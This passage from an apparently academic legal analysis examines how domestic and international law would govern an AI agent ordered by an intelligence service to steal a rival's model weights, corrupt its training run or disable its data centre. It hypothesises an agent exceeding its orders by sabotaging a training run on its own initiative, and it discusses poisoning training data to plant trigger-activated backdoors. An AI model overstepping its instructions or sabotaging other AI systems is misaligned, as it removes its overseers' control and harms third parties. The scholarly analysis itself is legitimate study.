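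British law deals mostly with liability. Under section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, a person who would be liable under British criminal or civil law for an act done abroad "shall not be so liable" if the Secretary of State, a senior minister, has authorized it. In its 2017 annual report, IPCO, the commissioner's office that oversees British intelligence, explained that an authorization could cover a single act or a range of activities, including support for covert operations overseas.

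Before authorizing acts under section 7, the minister must be satisfied that they are necessary for the agency's proper functions and that there are arrangements to keep their likely consequences reasonable. An authorization lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. In an urgent case a senior official can sign one with the minister's express approval, but it lapses after the fifth working day. Section 7 does not require the minister to consider international law.

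Parliament has widened the section since 1994. It originally applied to the Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6. By August 2026 it also applied to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and covered acts done inside Britain to equipment that the agency believes is abroad. An AI agent on a server in Cheltenham could therefore hack a foreign data centre under the section.

Under section 5 of the same act, a minister's warrant means that interference with property is not "unlawful", whereas section 7 removes the person's liability without declaring the conduct lawful. The difference matters little to a human spy, who avoids prison and damages either way. But section 7 protects "a person", and an AI agent is not a person and has no liability for the minister to remove.

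A designer could deal with this in several ways. An agent that followed the rules that would apply to a human in its place, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, would receive the same protection as the spy and could obey. An agent that required affirmative authorization could treat the minister's signature as permission, which is probably what Parliament intended. A very literal agent might conclude that the act was still unlawful and refuse.

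An agent that cared only about liability would be the most dangerous of these. Like Holmes's "bad man", it would consult the law only to predict punishment, which would make it an AI henchman whenever its principal was immune. A diplomat who drives drunk in a foreign capital may be immune from prosecution, but drunk driving is still illegal there. An agent that could not tell immunity from legality might accept an American president's criminal orders because he is immune for his core official acts.

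Requiring affirmative authorization is the most cautious option, but it can be too strict. The 1994 act states that there shall "continue to be" a Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), because the service had existed for decades without a statute. During those decades, an agent that required statutory authority would have refused all of MI6's work, and one that checked only for prohibitions would have accepted any operation abroad that British law happened not to forbid.

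### China and Germany

China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017 and amended in 2018, gives the country's intelligence services broad powers. Article 10 lets them use the means, methods and channels they need to carry out intelligence work at home and abroad. It requires no finding, time limit or report to legislators, though Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights. An agent that needed affirmative authorization to copy the weights could find it in Article 10, but it could check the order against little except necessity. The text does not make clear whether "intelligence work" includes sabotage, and any internal rules that answer the question are secret.

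German law gives foreigners abroad much more protection. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's basic rights bind its foreign intelligence service, the BND, even when it acts against foreigners outside Germany. Foreign journalists were among those who brought the case, which challenged mass surveillance of communications. The court held that the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press protected them, and that the statute governing the surveillance was unconstitutional. Parliament rewrote the statute in 2021. The new version allows the BND to break into foreigners' computer systems abroad to gather information, but an independent council must first review the order to do so.

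Six weeks after the German ruling, the American Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view, writing that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the American Constitution. The rule that a finding may not violate the Constitution therefore gives little protection to engineers at a foreign AI developer. They would have at least some constitutional rights against a German agent, although the German ruling concerned intercepted messages and does not settle what the BND may do to a company's model.

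These differences mean that "follow your own state's law" sets different standards in different states. Of four agents faithfully obeying it, one could check for a president's finding, another for a minister's signature, a third for necessity and a fourth for violations of a foreigner's basic rights.

### Orders 1 to 3 under American law

If the United States were the sponsoring state and its intelligence service gave the first three test orders, the approval and reporting rules in the table would probably apply. The table also includes the rules that would probably apply to the military if it took over the sabotage.

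| Order | Probable category | Approval by statute | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the weights | Intelligence collection | No finding | Intelligence committees, if significant |
| 2. Corrupt the training run | Covert action | Presidential finding | Intelligence committees, normally beforehand |
| 2, by the military | Clandestine cyber operation | President or defence secretary | Defence committees within 48 hours after, if sensitive |
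| 3. Disable the data centre | Covert action | Presidential finding | Intelligence committees, normally beforehand |
| 3, by the military | Cyber operation or use of force | President, or defence secretary for some cyber operations | Defence committees, and a War Powers report if forces enter hostilities |

An order to copy the weights is the easiest to approve. The covert action statute exempts activities whose "primary purpose" is to acquire intelligence, and Chesney found no comparable statutory requirement that the president approve such activities. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also exempts "lawfully authorized" intelligence activity by American agencies. Because this exemption depends on authorization, an agent would still have to establish that someone with the power to approve the operation had done so. An agent that searched only for prohibitions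 might find the exemption and skip this step.

Weights are also an unusual kind of intelligence because a service can use them as well as study them. Analysts might run the stolen model to learn what the rival can do, which is ordinary intelligence work. If the service gave the weights to an American developer to help the company catch up, it would be harder to argue that the primary purpose was to acquire intelligence. President Biden's 2022 executive order on signals intelligence ruled out collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allowed collecting them to protect national security. In an AI race, officials would probably argue that giving American companies an advantage protects national security. The order is also a weak limit because a president can revoke it.

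Corrupting the training run would need a finding if an intelligence agency did it, because the aim is to change economic and perhaps military conditions abroad without anyone knowing who was responsible. Officials could not easily avoid this requirement by calling the operation defensive and giving it to Cyber Command. Training a better model is not a cyberattack, so slowing the training would not "disrupt, defeat, and deter" one. A wish to stay ahead of the rival would not be enough, but the military would have a better argument if it had evidence that the rival was using the developer's models to attack American networks, or if the sabotage was part of an approved plan for expected hostilities.

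Chesney observed that the same malicious code may be able both to collect information from a system and to disrupt it, and that the statute does not specify when to judge its primary purpose. An agent might enter the developer's network to copy the weights, stay there for two months and then receive an order to corrupt the next run. It would have entered without a finding but would now need one. A law-following agent should therefore check its authority again whenever its task changes, even if it already has all the access it needs.

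Disabling the data centre is more serious because people could be hurt. Under the covert action statute, a significant risk of loss of life is a reason to notify Congress of a new step under an existing finding. If the president used the armed forces, the War Powers Resolution would require him to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 or 90 days unless Congress approved. The Resolution may not apply to an AI agent that overheats a building from a server in Maryland, because it is doubtful that this counts as sending forces into hostilities.

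Krass believed that the president can order force for an important national interest without asking Congress first, if the operation is too limited in "nature, scope, and duration" to be a war. A single strike on a data centre might fit this description, though a response from the rival could change that. She also told the committee that she could think of no case in which secrecy would make an otherwise unlawful use of force lawful under domestic law.

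Some criminal statutes might still prohibit the operation. One makes it a crime to conspire inside the United States to destroy a foreign government's property while the two countries are at peace. It probably wouldn't cover a private data centre, but it would seem to cover one belonging to the rival state. Government lawyers would probably reply that such statutes contain an unwritten exception for officials acting with public authority. A 2010 Justice Department memorandum applied this exception to a proposed CIA operation to kill an American overseas, and the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) questioned Simmons about it. The agent would have to decide whether to accept the exception, which raises the large question of how far it should trust government lawyers on such points.

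So all three orders could be lawful under American law if the authorized officials signed the required documents. If the AI refused an order, it would most likely be because one of those documents was missing.

### Procedure as a restraint

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, argues in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) that the covert action statute's procedures are valuable because they make the president directly accountable and push the government to consider alternatives. Members of Congress who see a finding in advance can question whether the operation is necessary and what would happen if it became public. Several administrations have also had a group of lawyers from different agencies review draft findings.

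Chesney similarly argues that a president who has signed a finding cannot later deny knowing about the operation, so his staff have a reason to screen out risky proposals. Drafting the finding also brings in departments with competing interests, which may ask for changes or oppose the plan. The State Department, for instance, would have to deal with the rival if anyone discovered the operation against its training run.

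Deeks proposes a similar statute for the riskiest national security AI, including tools that could start a conflict, use physical force on their own or cause dangerous tensions if a rival discovered them. The president would sign an "AI Determination" that describes the tool, names the agencies allowed to use it and concludes that its benefits outweigh its risks. The president would then notify Congress. An agent capable of carrying out the test orders would probably need such a determination. The determination would have to find that using the tool does not violate the Constitution or American law, but, as under the covert action statute, it would not have to find that the use complies with international law.

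In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), Deeks predicts that states will struggle to agree on binding international rules and will set most norms domestically. She also expects them to use espionage and covert action to slow what they see as their adversaries' misuse of AI, which would make operations like the test orders part of how states police one another's AI. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that in a March 2026 lecture she still considered domestic oversight more promising than international agreements, although she expected the UN Charter and the laws of armed conflict to keep playing a role.

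In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks explains that this oversight can work badly because congressional committees are thinly staffed, courts largely defer to the executive, and even the users of AI systems cannot follow the systems' reasoning. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, adds that notification rules are written for separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run continuously. An agent inside a developer's network might make thousands of small decisions under one finding, and it would be hard to say which ones Congress should hear about.

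The covert action statute also gives Congress no automatic way to end an operation. An opinion piece in Common Dreams contrasts it with the War Powers Resolution, under which the president must stop if Congress does nothing. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring government agencies to get affirmative approval from Congress before deploying AI in certain high-risk areas. This would give legislators a veto that they do not have over the president's covert action findings, though they would be approving a type of use and might never learn about a particular target.

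Deeks seems right that procedure restrains presidents to some extent, mainly by giving officials a chance to object. A law-following agent could make the procedure more reliable. In 1985 the CIA helped with the Iran shipment before any finding existed, and an agent that had to see a signed finding first would have refused. But everyone who takes part in the procedure works for the sponsoring state. They may worry about retaliation or embarrassment, and one of them may write a memo explaining that the operation violates the UN Charter. If the president signs anyway, an agent that follows only American law will corrupt the training run despite the memo.

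## What international law forbids, permits and leaves disputed

A government lawyer writing such a memo would have to check several rules of international law. The ban on force concerns violence, and the ban on intervention concerns coercion. Some states also recognize a rule of sovereignty that forbids the intrusion itself. A single operation can break all of these rules or none. States generally accept the bans on force and intervention but disagree about how far they reach. For hacking, they also disagree about whether the sovereignty rule exists.

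### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which the Justice Department's lawyers left aside before the Venezuela raid, bars states from using or threatening force against one another. Customary international law contains the same ban. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force to deal with a threat to peace, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", though it must immediately report its actions to the Council. Force is also lawful if the state where it is used consents, for example when a government invites a foreign army to help it fight rebels.

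The Charter does not define force. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, it means armed force. The weapon can be a missile, malware or an AI system, because what matters is the effect. Physical harm to people or property can clearly qualify. A growing number of states would include operations that stop computers from working or alter data, if the results are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway and a few others would also include severe economic damage, such as sabotage of a country's banks. Buchan thinks this is too broad, because the ban is meant to prevent violence.

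Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 2(4) covers minor incidents. Some think it covers any force, however slight, while Buchan thinks the harm must be fairly serious. Merely getting into a foreign network is not enough on either view. States do not treat even planting attack software as a use of force, though it may be an unlawful threat of force. Copying the rival developer's weights (order 1) isn't force, because it damages nothing.

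Disabling the data centre (order 3) is very different because equipment that needs replacing is physical damage. It makes no legal difference whether the agent sent a drone or switched off the cooling. Burning out a few pumps might not be serious enough to count as a use of force, but putting a large data centre out of action for months almost certainly would be. Governments can still be reluctant to use the word "force". Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, point out in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has officially called it one.

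Corn and Jensen's main subject is close to order 2. They ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by corrupting Chinese developers' training data, and conclude that this is unlikely to amount to force. Buchan would be more willing to count altering data as force, but he would still require serious harm. If the corrupted model only performed worse than its developer hoped, the harm would be commercial. The sabotage would look more like an attack if the developer had put the model in charge of air traffic control and planes crashed.

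### Nicaragua v. United States

The leading case on how these rules differ arose from a covert US operation in Nicaragua. After the 1979 revolution there, the United States at first gave the new government economic aid. It ended the aid in April 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was supplying guerrillas in El Salvador, and went on to support the contras, armed groups fighting the Nicaraguan government. Congress set aside money for this support in 1983. According to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a press summary of the judgment, the president authorized a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports in late 1983 or early 1984. People paid by the agency laid mines in or near three ports, nobody warned international shipping, and the explosions caused injuries and damage.

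Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. When it lost that argument, it withdrew from the case, and the judges continued without it. They relied on customary international law because the terms on which the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction prevented them from applying the UN Charter directly.

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three on each point, that the United States had broken international law in Nicaragua. It had intervened in the country's affairs by arming, training and financing the contras, used unlawful force by attacking ports and a naval base, and violated Nicaragua's sovereignty through unauthorized flights. Laying mines in Nicaraguan waters broke all three rules. The president had approved the mining and Congress had funded the wider campaign, so an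 AI agent that followed only American law might well have laid the mines.

When the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, the International Court of Justice (1986) held that a state may use force on another's behalf only if that other state has suffered an armed attack, says so and asks for help. Whether a use of force counts as an armed attack depends on the "scale and effects" of the operation. A "mere frontier incident" does not qualify, and neither does giving weapons to rebels, though this may still be unlawful force or intervention. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without gaining the right to respond with force.

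This standard makes self-defence a poor justification for the test orders. Corn and Jensen accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but they think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as one. A state may not bomb a rival's factory just because it is alarmed that the factory is building bombers.

### When interference becomes coercion

The Court also defined the rule against intervention, which a state breaks if it uses coercion to influence choices that another state is entitled to make freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Supporting an armed rebellion is clearly coercion, but criticism and offers of aid are not.

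The judges accepted that states often intervene in one another's affairs, but did not think this had changed the rule. Breaches can help to create a new rule if the states involved claim a legal right to act as they do. The United States had sometimes given political reasons for intervening in other countries, but had not claimed a general legal right to do so. Governments that ran covert operations mostly denied them, so a law-following agent should not conclude from the long history of such operations that they have become lawful.

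Order 1 probably does not break the rule against intervention, since the rival can still choose its own AI policy after the agent copies the weights. Order 3 probably breaks it, because the Court considered coercion "particularly obvious" where a state intervenes by force.

Order 2 is harder to classify. Corn and Jensen think the answer depends on the intended result. Corrupting the data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate what China does or to take away something it has a right to decide. The sponsoring state would clearly be using coercion if it threatened to ruin every training run until the rival's government accepted limits on AI. Under order 2, the state acts secretly and makes no demand, and the rival's government remains free to pursue the same policy, though with a worse model. But a government whose policy keeps failing because of sabotage might reasonably reply that it has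 lost its freedom to choose. The rival would probably have a better case if the developer were a state laboratory rather than a private company.

### Sovereignty in computer networks

All states accept the principle of sovereignty, which is a state's authority over its own territory, but they disagree about whether hacking into a foreign network is unlawful when it involves neither force nor coercion. The ruling on the American flights shows that entering a country's airspace without permission can be unlawful by itself, but it does not settle whether the same is true of entering a network.

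*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments into three camps on sovereignty in cyberspace. The African Union, which represents 55 states, and France hold that any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful, even if it does no harm. Most Western states accept a sovereignty rule but hold that an operation must have certain effects to violate it. They broadly agree with the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, under which those effects are physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The third camp wants to keep more freedom to operate abroad. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has declined to accept that a sovereignty rule exists in cyberspace and has relied instead on a broad reading of non-intervention. The United States has avoided a clear position.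 In 2021 it acknowledged only that a cyber operation on another state's territory could violate international law "in certain circumstances".

The African Union and France would consider order 1 a violation as soon as the agent entered the developer's network. Most Western states probably would not, because the developer's computers would work just as well after the theft. The United Kingdom would not consider it a violation either.

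It is unclear whether order 2 meets the middle camp's test. The damage exists as soon as training ends, because the model is already worse than it should be. One lawyer could call this a loss of functionality, while another could reply that the computers worked perfectly and produced a poor model. Kurosaki discusses a subtler attack, in which someone poisons training data so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. That model may seem normal for years, which makes any loss of functionality very hard to prove.

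### Espionage

No general treaty bans espionage, and most states spy, so some lawyers infer that international law permits it. Corn and Jensen make the narrower claim that no rule makes espionage wrongful in itself, and they think the same is true of cyber sabotage. Others accept that spying itself is not banned but argue that the methods a state uses to spy can still be unlawful.

A spy flight over another country can fall short of force and still be unlawful. In 1960 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to condemn American U-2 flights over its territory as aggression, and the Council refused. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American flights over Nicaragua, some of which Nicaragua said were for gathering intelligence, had violated its sovereignty. Scholars disagree about whether hacking is more like flying over a country or listening to its radio signals from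 outside.

States' views on industrial spying may also be changing. Austria said in 2024 that industrial cyber espionage could breach a state's sovereignty, a position directly relevant to theft from an AI developer. Kurosaki argues that positions like Austria's and the African Union's are weakening the traditional tolerance of espionage.

Kurosaki also thinks model weights are a different kind of secret. In 2015 hackers took background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. A former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". The information in those records could help a rival, whereas a stolen model can be put to work immediately. The developer still has its own copy, so Kurosaki overstates this a little when he writes that a state which loses the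 weights loses the capability. But the thief can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the stolen copy back.

Even if international law does not forbid espionage, it does not authorize it. An agent that looked for a prohibition before copying the weights would have to decide which side of the dispute over sovereignty is right. An agent that required affirmative permission would have to rely on domestic law for it.

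### The cost of resisting a sovereignty rule

Kurosaki mainly argues that resisting a sovereignty rule now leaves states' own AI systems exposed. British and American intelligence agencies break into many foreign networks, and a strict rule would make those intrusions unlawful. But if a rival copied an American developer's weights, the United States would have no clear basis for calling the theft a breach of international law. Britain would be in a worse position because it has openly declined to accept the rule. In April 2023 it hosted a trial in which American, Australian and British drones worked together while engineers retrained the drones' AI models in flight. Kurosaki thinks that if an adversary had poisoned the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty.

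Kurosaki sees several American measures as implicit claims that stealing or poisoning AI infrastructure is wrongful. In 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the most advanced model weights, though the government withdrew them that May. An executive order of June 2026 made the cyber defence of AI systems a priority. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group whose 24 signatories have promised to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Kurosaki says Washington must soon decide whether to adopt the African Union's view, but not that it must adopt it.

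Kurosaki also predicts that customary law will move towards the stricter rule, but this is less certain than the paradox. A government can keep its weights secret and prosecute anyone who steals them without believing that international law forbids other states from trying to steal them. Kurosaki concedes that domestic legislation is not in itself evidence of such a belief. He argues, following the Nicaragua judgment, that a state which hacks and denies it does not weaken the rule. But that argument applies only to a rule that already exists. A new rule needs general practice as well as that belief, and states with capable hackers do not seem to be giving up hacking.

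If the stricter rule develops, Britain might be exempt from it because it objected openly while the rule was forming. The United States may find it harder to claim an exemption because it has avoided taking a position rather than objecting.

### Countermeasures

The Articles on State Responsibility allow a wronged state to respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, if it meets certain conditions. Countermeasures must target the state that committed the wrong, aim to make it stop or make amends, be proportionate to the injury, and not involve force. The injured state should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it can act without delay in an emergency. It should choose reversible measures where possible and end them once the other state complies. For example, if a rival's intelligence service shut down hospital computers, the victim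 state might lawfully disrupt the servers behind the attack until it stopped.

Building AI quickly is not a wrong of this kind. Corn and Jensen think that in most cases China's AI research is not prohibited intervention, so it would not justify countermeasures. Even if a rival had committed such a wrong, order 2 would be an odd response, because a rival that did not know anyone had corrupted its training run would not realize it was supposed to change its behaviour.

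If the rival stole the sponsoring state's own weights first, France, as the sponsor, could call the theft a violation of its sovereignty and consider countermeasures. On the United Kingdom's reading of the law, the theft would not violate its sovereignty, so it could not take countermeasures unless the rival had broken some other rule. It could still use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats. It might also plead necessity, but that plea requires a grave and imminent peril, and Kurosaki describes it as narrow and contested.

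### Results for orders 1 to 3

The table applies these rules to cases where the rival has not wronged the sponsoring state and neither the rival nor the Security Council has agreed to the operation. "Clear" means few governments or scholars would disagree, "probable" means the better arguments favor one answer, and "disputed" means serious authorities conflict or the rule gives no firm answer.

| Order | Force | Intervention | Sovereignty | Overall |
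|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the weights | No breach (clear) | No breach (probable) | Disputed | Disputed |
| 2. Corrupt the training run | No breach (probable) | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| 3. Disable the data centre | Breach (clear if the damage is serious) | Breach (probable) | Breach (probable) | Unlawful (clear) |

Whether an agent told to obey international law would carry out Order 1 depends almost entirely on the sovereignty dispute. The agent would refuse to copy the weights if it adopted the French reading, but would copy them if it adopted the British one.

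Order 2 has the same overall result but is harder to defend. The sponsoring state would have to show both that secret sabotage is not coercive and that either there is no sovereignty rule or the damage does not count as a loss of functionality.

A presidential finding would not change any of these results, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law.

### Sabotage as deterrence

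Orders 2 and 3 resemble Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy named by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state far ahead in AI might dominate the others, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should try to race far ahead. The three regard this as the situation states are in by default.

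They describe a series of escalating actions, starting with espionage. The next is covert sabotage, which is very nearly order 2. Insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade training so that the finished AI performs poorly. States could then attack data centres and, in dire circumstances, might resort to wider hostilities. They note that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

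Corn and Jensen make the best legal case for the milder measures on the escalation ladder. They think carefully designed cyber tools could slow a rival's AI research without amounting to a use of force or a prohibited intervention, though they stress that they are not recommending this. They test sabotage only against those two rules and do not consider a separate rule of sovereignty. A lawyer for France or the African Union would argue that entering the network without permission already violates sovereignty.

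The case for striking a data centre has to rest on survival. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A supporter of MAIM could argue that waiting for a superhuman AI to attack would mean waiting until defence was impossible. This is a serious strategic argument, but the Court was discussing self-defence, which requires an armed attack or at least an imminent one. If fear of a rival's future power were enough, each side in the race could lawfully bomb the other's data centres first. Necessity does not help either, because it cannot justify aggression.

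The threat itself may also be unlawful. Article 2(4) forbids threatening force as well as using it, and the 1996 opinion holds that a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. A president who publicly promised to bomb any data centre above a certain size would probably violate the Charter even if no attack followed. A rival's unspoken expectation of an attack is much harder to call a threat. MAIM could therefore avoid this objection if it relied on mutual suspicion rather than explicit threats, but governments would then have less chance to say clearly what would provoke them.

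In wartime an attack on a data centre must also satisfy the law of armed conflict. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, examine whether such buildings are lawful targets. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also treats the lawfulness of targeting data centres as a serious question, though a commercial data centre is not obviously military.

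Iran claimed that the Amazon centres supported enemy military and intelligence activities. Moffet and Travers found no public evidence of this and think the strikes were probably war crimes. They had too little information to judge the attacks in Tehran, but warn that such strikes risk being indiscriminate. Even if a military uses a data centre, the same building may run software for hospitals or water supplies, and a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. An agent given order 3 in wartime would need to know who else depended on the building. A strike on a lawful target can still be part of an unlawful war. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that neither of the Charter's exceptions covered the American campaign against Iran.

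### When an agent's act is the state's own

A state is responsible for what its agencies and armed forces do, and for people who act on its instructions. The United States was therefore responsible for the mines in Nicaragua. The Court found that the United States had also encouraged the contras to violate humanitarian law by giving them a manual on psychological operations, but it did not find that any such violations were acts of the United States.

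An AI agent is neither an official nor a hired person, which makes it harder to attribute its acts to a state. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that the Articles on State Responsibility always presuppose some human conduct. An operator who nominally supervises a fast, opaque system may have no real influence over it, so Boutin traces the result instead to the people who chose to deploy the system and set its limits. Other scholars simply attribute to the state whatever its forces do, with or without AI. The test orders would be easy cases on either view, because an official at the intelligence service gives each of them.

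Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does more than its orders require. Suppose an intelligence service tells its agent only to copy a model's weights, and the agent also corrupts the training run because this would help its principal. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, cites the rule that a state is responsible for its agencies' actions even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. He would hold a state responsible for the foreseeable results of using AI in a cyber operation, and gives the spread of Stuxnet beyond its intended target as an example of a foreseeable risk. By contrast, Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes AI agents' actions as not directly attributable to a state. That seems right for an agent that a private company runs, but much less so for one that an intelligence service has sent into a foreign network.

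A state is responsible for an act attributed to it only if the act also breaks a rule. Most scholars who write on the subject think a state violates the ban on force in Article 2(4) only if it intended to use force. On that view, an agent that accidentally burned out a data centre while copying files would not have put its state in breach. Buchan rejects the intent requirement and would judge the act by the harm it caused. If he is right, an agent following international law should consider what might go wrong as well as what its principal wants.

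A state may be responsible for failing to prevent an act that was not its own. Suppose a private developer in the sponsoring state sends its own agent to steal the rival's weights, without any instruction from the government. If the government knew and did nothing, the rival could argue that the government had failed in its duty of due diligence, much as Albania did over the mines in its waters. Just Security considers it arguable that states have a duty of care over the AI agents they allow people to develop and deploy on their territory, and would extend that duty to malfunctions as well as misuse. Such a duty requires only reasonable efforts, so a government that investigated promptly and still failed to stop the theft might not be in breach. The same duty could apply to order 4 if the sponsoring state skipped its safety tests and the untested model then caused harm abroad.

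## When international law binds officials through domestic law

An agent that follows only its own state's law may still have to obey some of these international rules, because most states have incorporated at least part of international law into their domestic law. Someone who prefers that the agent follow domestic law could therefore reply that the two conflict less than they seem to. If the sponsoring state's law already includes the ban on force, an agent that obeys that law will refuse to disable the rival's data centre (order 3), and nobody has to choose between legal systems. Whether this reply works depends on how each state incorporates international law, and American lawyers still disagree about how far the United States does so.

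### One legal system or two

Monism is the view that international and domestic law belong to a single legal system. Dualism is the view that they are separate, so an international rule applies inside a state only if domestic law gives it effect. Lawyers also describe states as monist or dualist, and Britain is the usual example of a dualist state, at least for treaties. Its ministers can sign a treaty, but the treaty doesn't change anyone's rights at home until Parliament passes an act. Otherwise the government could change domestic law without Parliament by signing a treaty. Most states mix the two approaches, and many treat customary international law differently from treaties.

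Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, was the best-known monist. He held that a norm belongs to a legal system if a higher norm authorized someone to make it. A parking fine is valid because of a bylaw, the bylaw because of a statute, and the statute because of the constitution. The chain ends in a "basic norm", which lawyers presuppose and nobody enacted. Kelsen thought international law could stand above every constitution, since it entitles whoever effectively controls a territory to make law there. He admitted that a lawyer could instead start from a national constitution and treat international law as valid because the constitution accepts it. He considered the choice political.

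An agent built on Kelsen's theory might obey an order that breached international law. Kelsen compared a statute that breaches international law to an unconstitutional statute that no court has struck down. The statute breaching international law remains valid, although the state has committed a wrong by enacting it and other states may respond. A presidential finding that ordered a breach of the UN Charter could likewise remain valid American law.

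Hart, whose internal point of view is the model for law-following AI, explained membership in a legal system by what officials do. Judges and other officials share a practice of identifying law by certain tests, such as enactment by Parliament, which he called the rule of recognition. In an essay on Kelsen, he imagined a British statute declaring the law of the Soviet Union valid. The statute would change nothing in Moscow, where judges would go on applying Soviet law because of their own practice. For Hart, then, the fact that international law "authorizes" states to legislate does little to show that international and domestic law form one system. The UN Charter is part of American law if American officials accept treaties of its kind as a source of law.

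Hart's account is more useful to a designer because a designer can look up constitutions, judgments and official practice, but not a basic norm. But it gives no clear answer where officials disagree with one another, as they do in the United States.

### Four American rules

The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", alongside the Constitution and federal statutes. It covers customary international law in much less detail. The Supreme Court has worked out the details in cases over two centuries.

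In 1804 Chief Justice John Marshall endorsed the principle that courts should never read a federal statute as breaking international law if it can be read another way. The case concerned the *Charming Betsy*, a schooner that an American frigate had taken from a French privateer in 1800. Congress had banned trade with France, and the frigate's captain believed that the schooner's owner, Jared Shattuck, was an American evading the ban. Shattuck came from Connecticut, but he had lived since childhood on the Danish island of St Thomas and had sworn allegiance to Denmark. Marshall read the ban as not covering Shattuck, so the government could not keep the ship.

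The covert action statute doesn't mention custom or treaties, and an agent that applied the *Charming Betsy* rule would not take that silence as permission to break international law. It would therefore reject Combe's view that the statute itself authorizes covert operations that do so. The rule would not exclude Krass's view, because she located the power in the Constitution and the rule concerns only how to read statutes.

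The leading case on custom is the Supreme Court's *The Paquete Habana* (1900). During the war with Spain, the American navy blockaded Cuba and seized two small fishing boats. No treaty or statute protected them, but the Court reviewed several centuries of practice and found a customary rule that navies do not capture coastal fishing boats. It held that "international law is part of our law" and ordered the government to return the proceeds from selling the boats, with damages.

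The same passage lets courts turn to custom only where there is no treaty and no "controlling executive or legislative act or judicial ...". The Court did not define a controlling executive act, but a general order was evidently not enough. As *The Power of the Executive Branch of the United States Government* points out, the owners won although the navy was enforcing a blockade that the president had proclaimed. The admiral had asked Washington for authority to detain fishermen, and the guarded reply covered those who ran the blockade or seemed likely to help the enemy. In 1986 a federal appeals court took a looser view, holding that the attorney general's decision to detain a group of Cuban migrants indefinitely was a controlling executive act, even though the detention breached custom.

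An AI agent could easily be in the admiral's position. If the service told the agent only to "slow the rival's programme down", customary international law would still limit how it did so. A signed finding that specifically approved an attack on the data centre would be much more likely to count as a controlling executive act.

American courts do not apply all treaties directly. Texas sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled in the *Avena* case that the United States had to review his conviction and those of dozens of other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying that state courts would comply. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the *Avena* judgment created an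 international obligation for the United States but was not automatically binding in American courts. A treaty is binding there only if Congress implements it or the treaty itself shows that it is meant to be self-executing. Bush's memorandum did not make the judgment binding on state courts either. The American Society of International Law noted that Mexico could still pursue the matter politically.

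A later statute can override even a self-executing treaty. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), New York merchants had imported sugar from the Dominican Republic. A treaty promised Dominican goods duties no higher than those on other countries' goods, and Hawaiian sugar entered free, so the merchants argued that they owed no duty. But Congress had imposed the duty in a later statute. The Supreme Court held that a self-executing treaty and a statute have equal rank, and that the more recent one prevails when they conflict. If the Dominican Republic objected, it could complain to the American government. Under the same rule, a later self-executing treaty can override an earlier statute.

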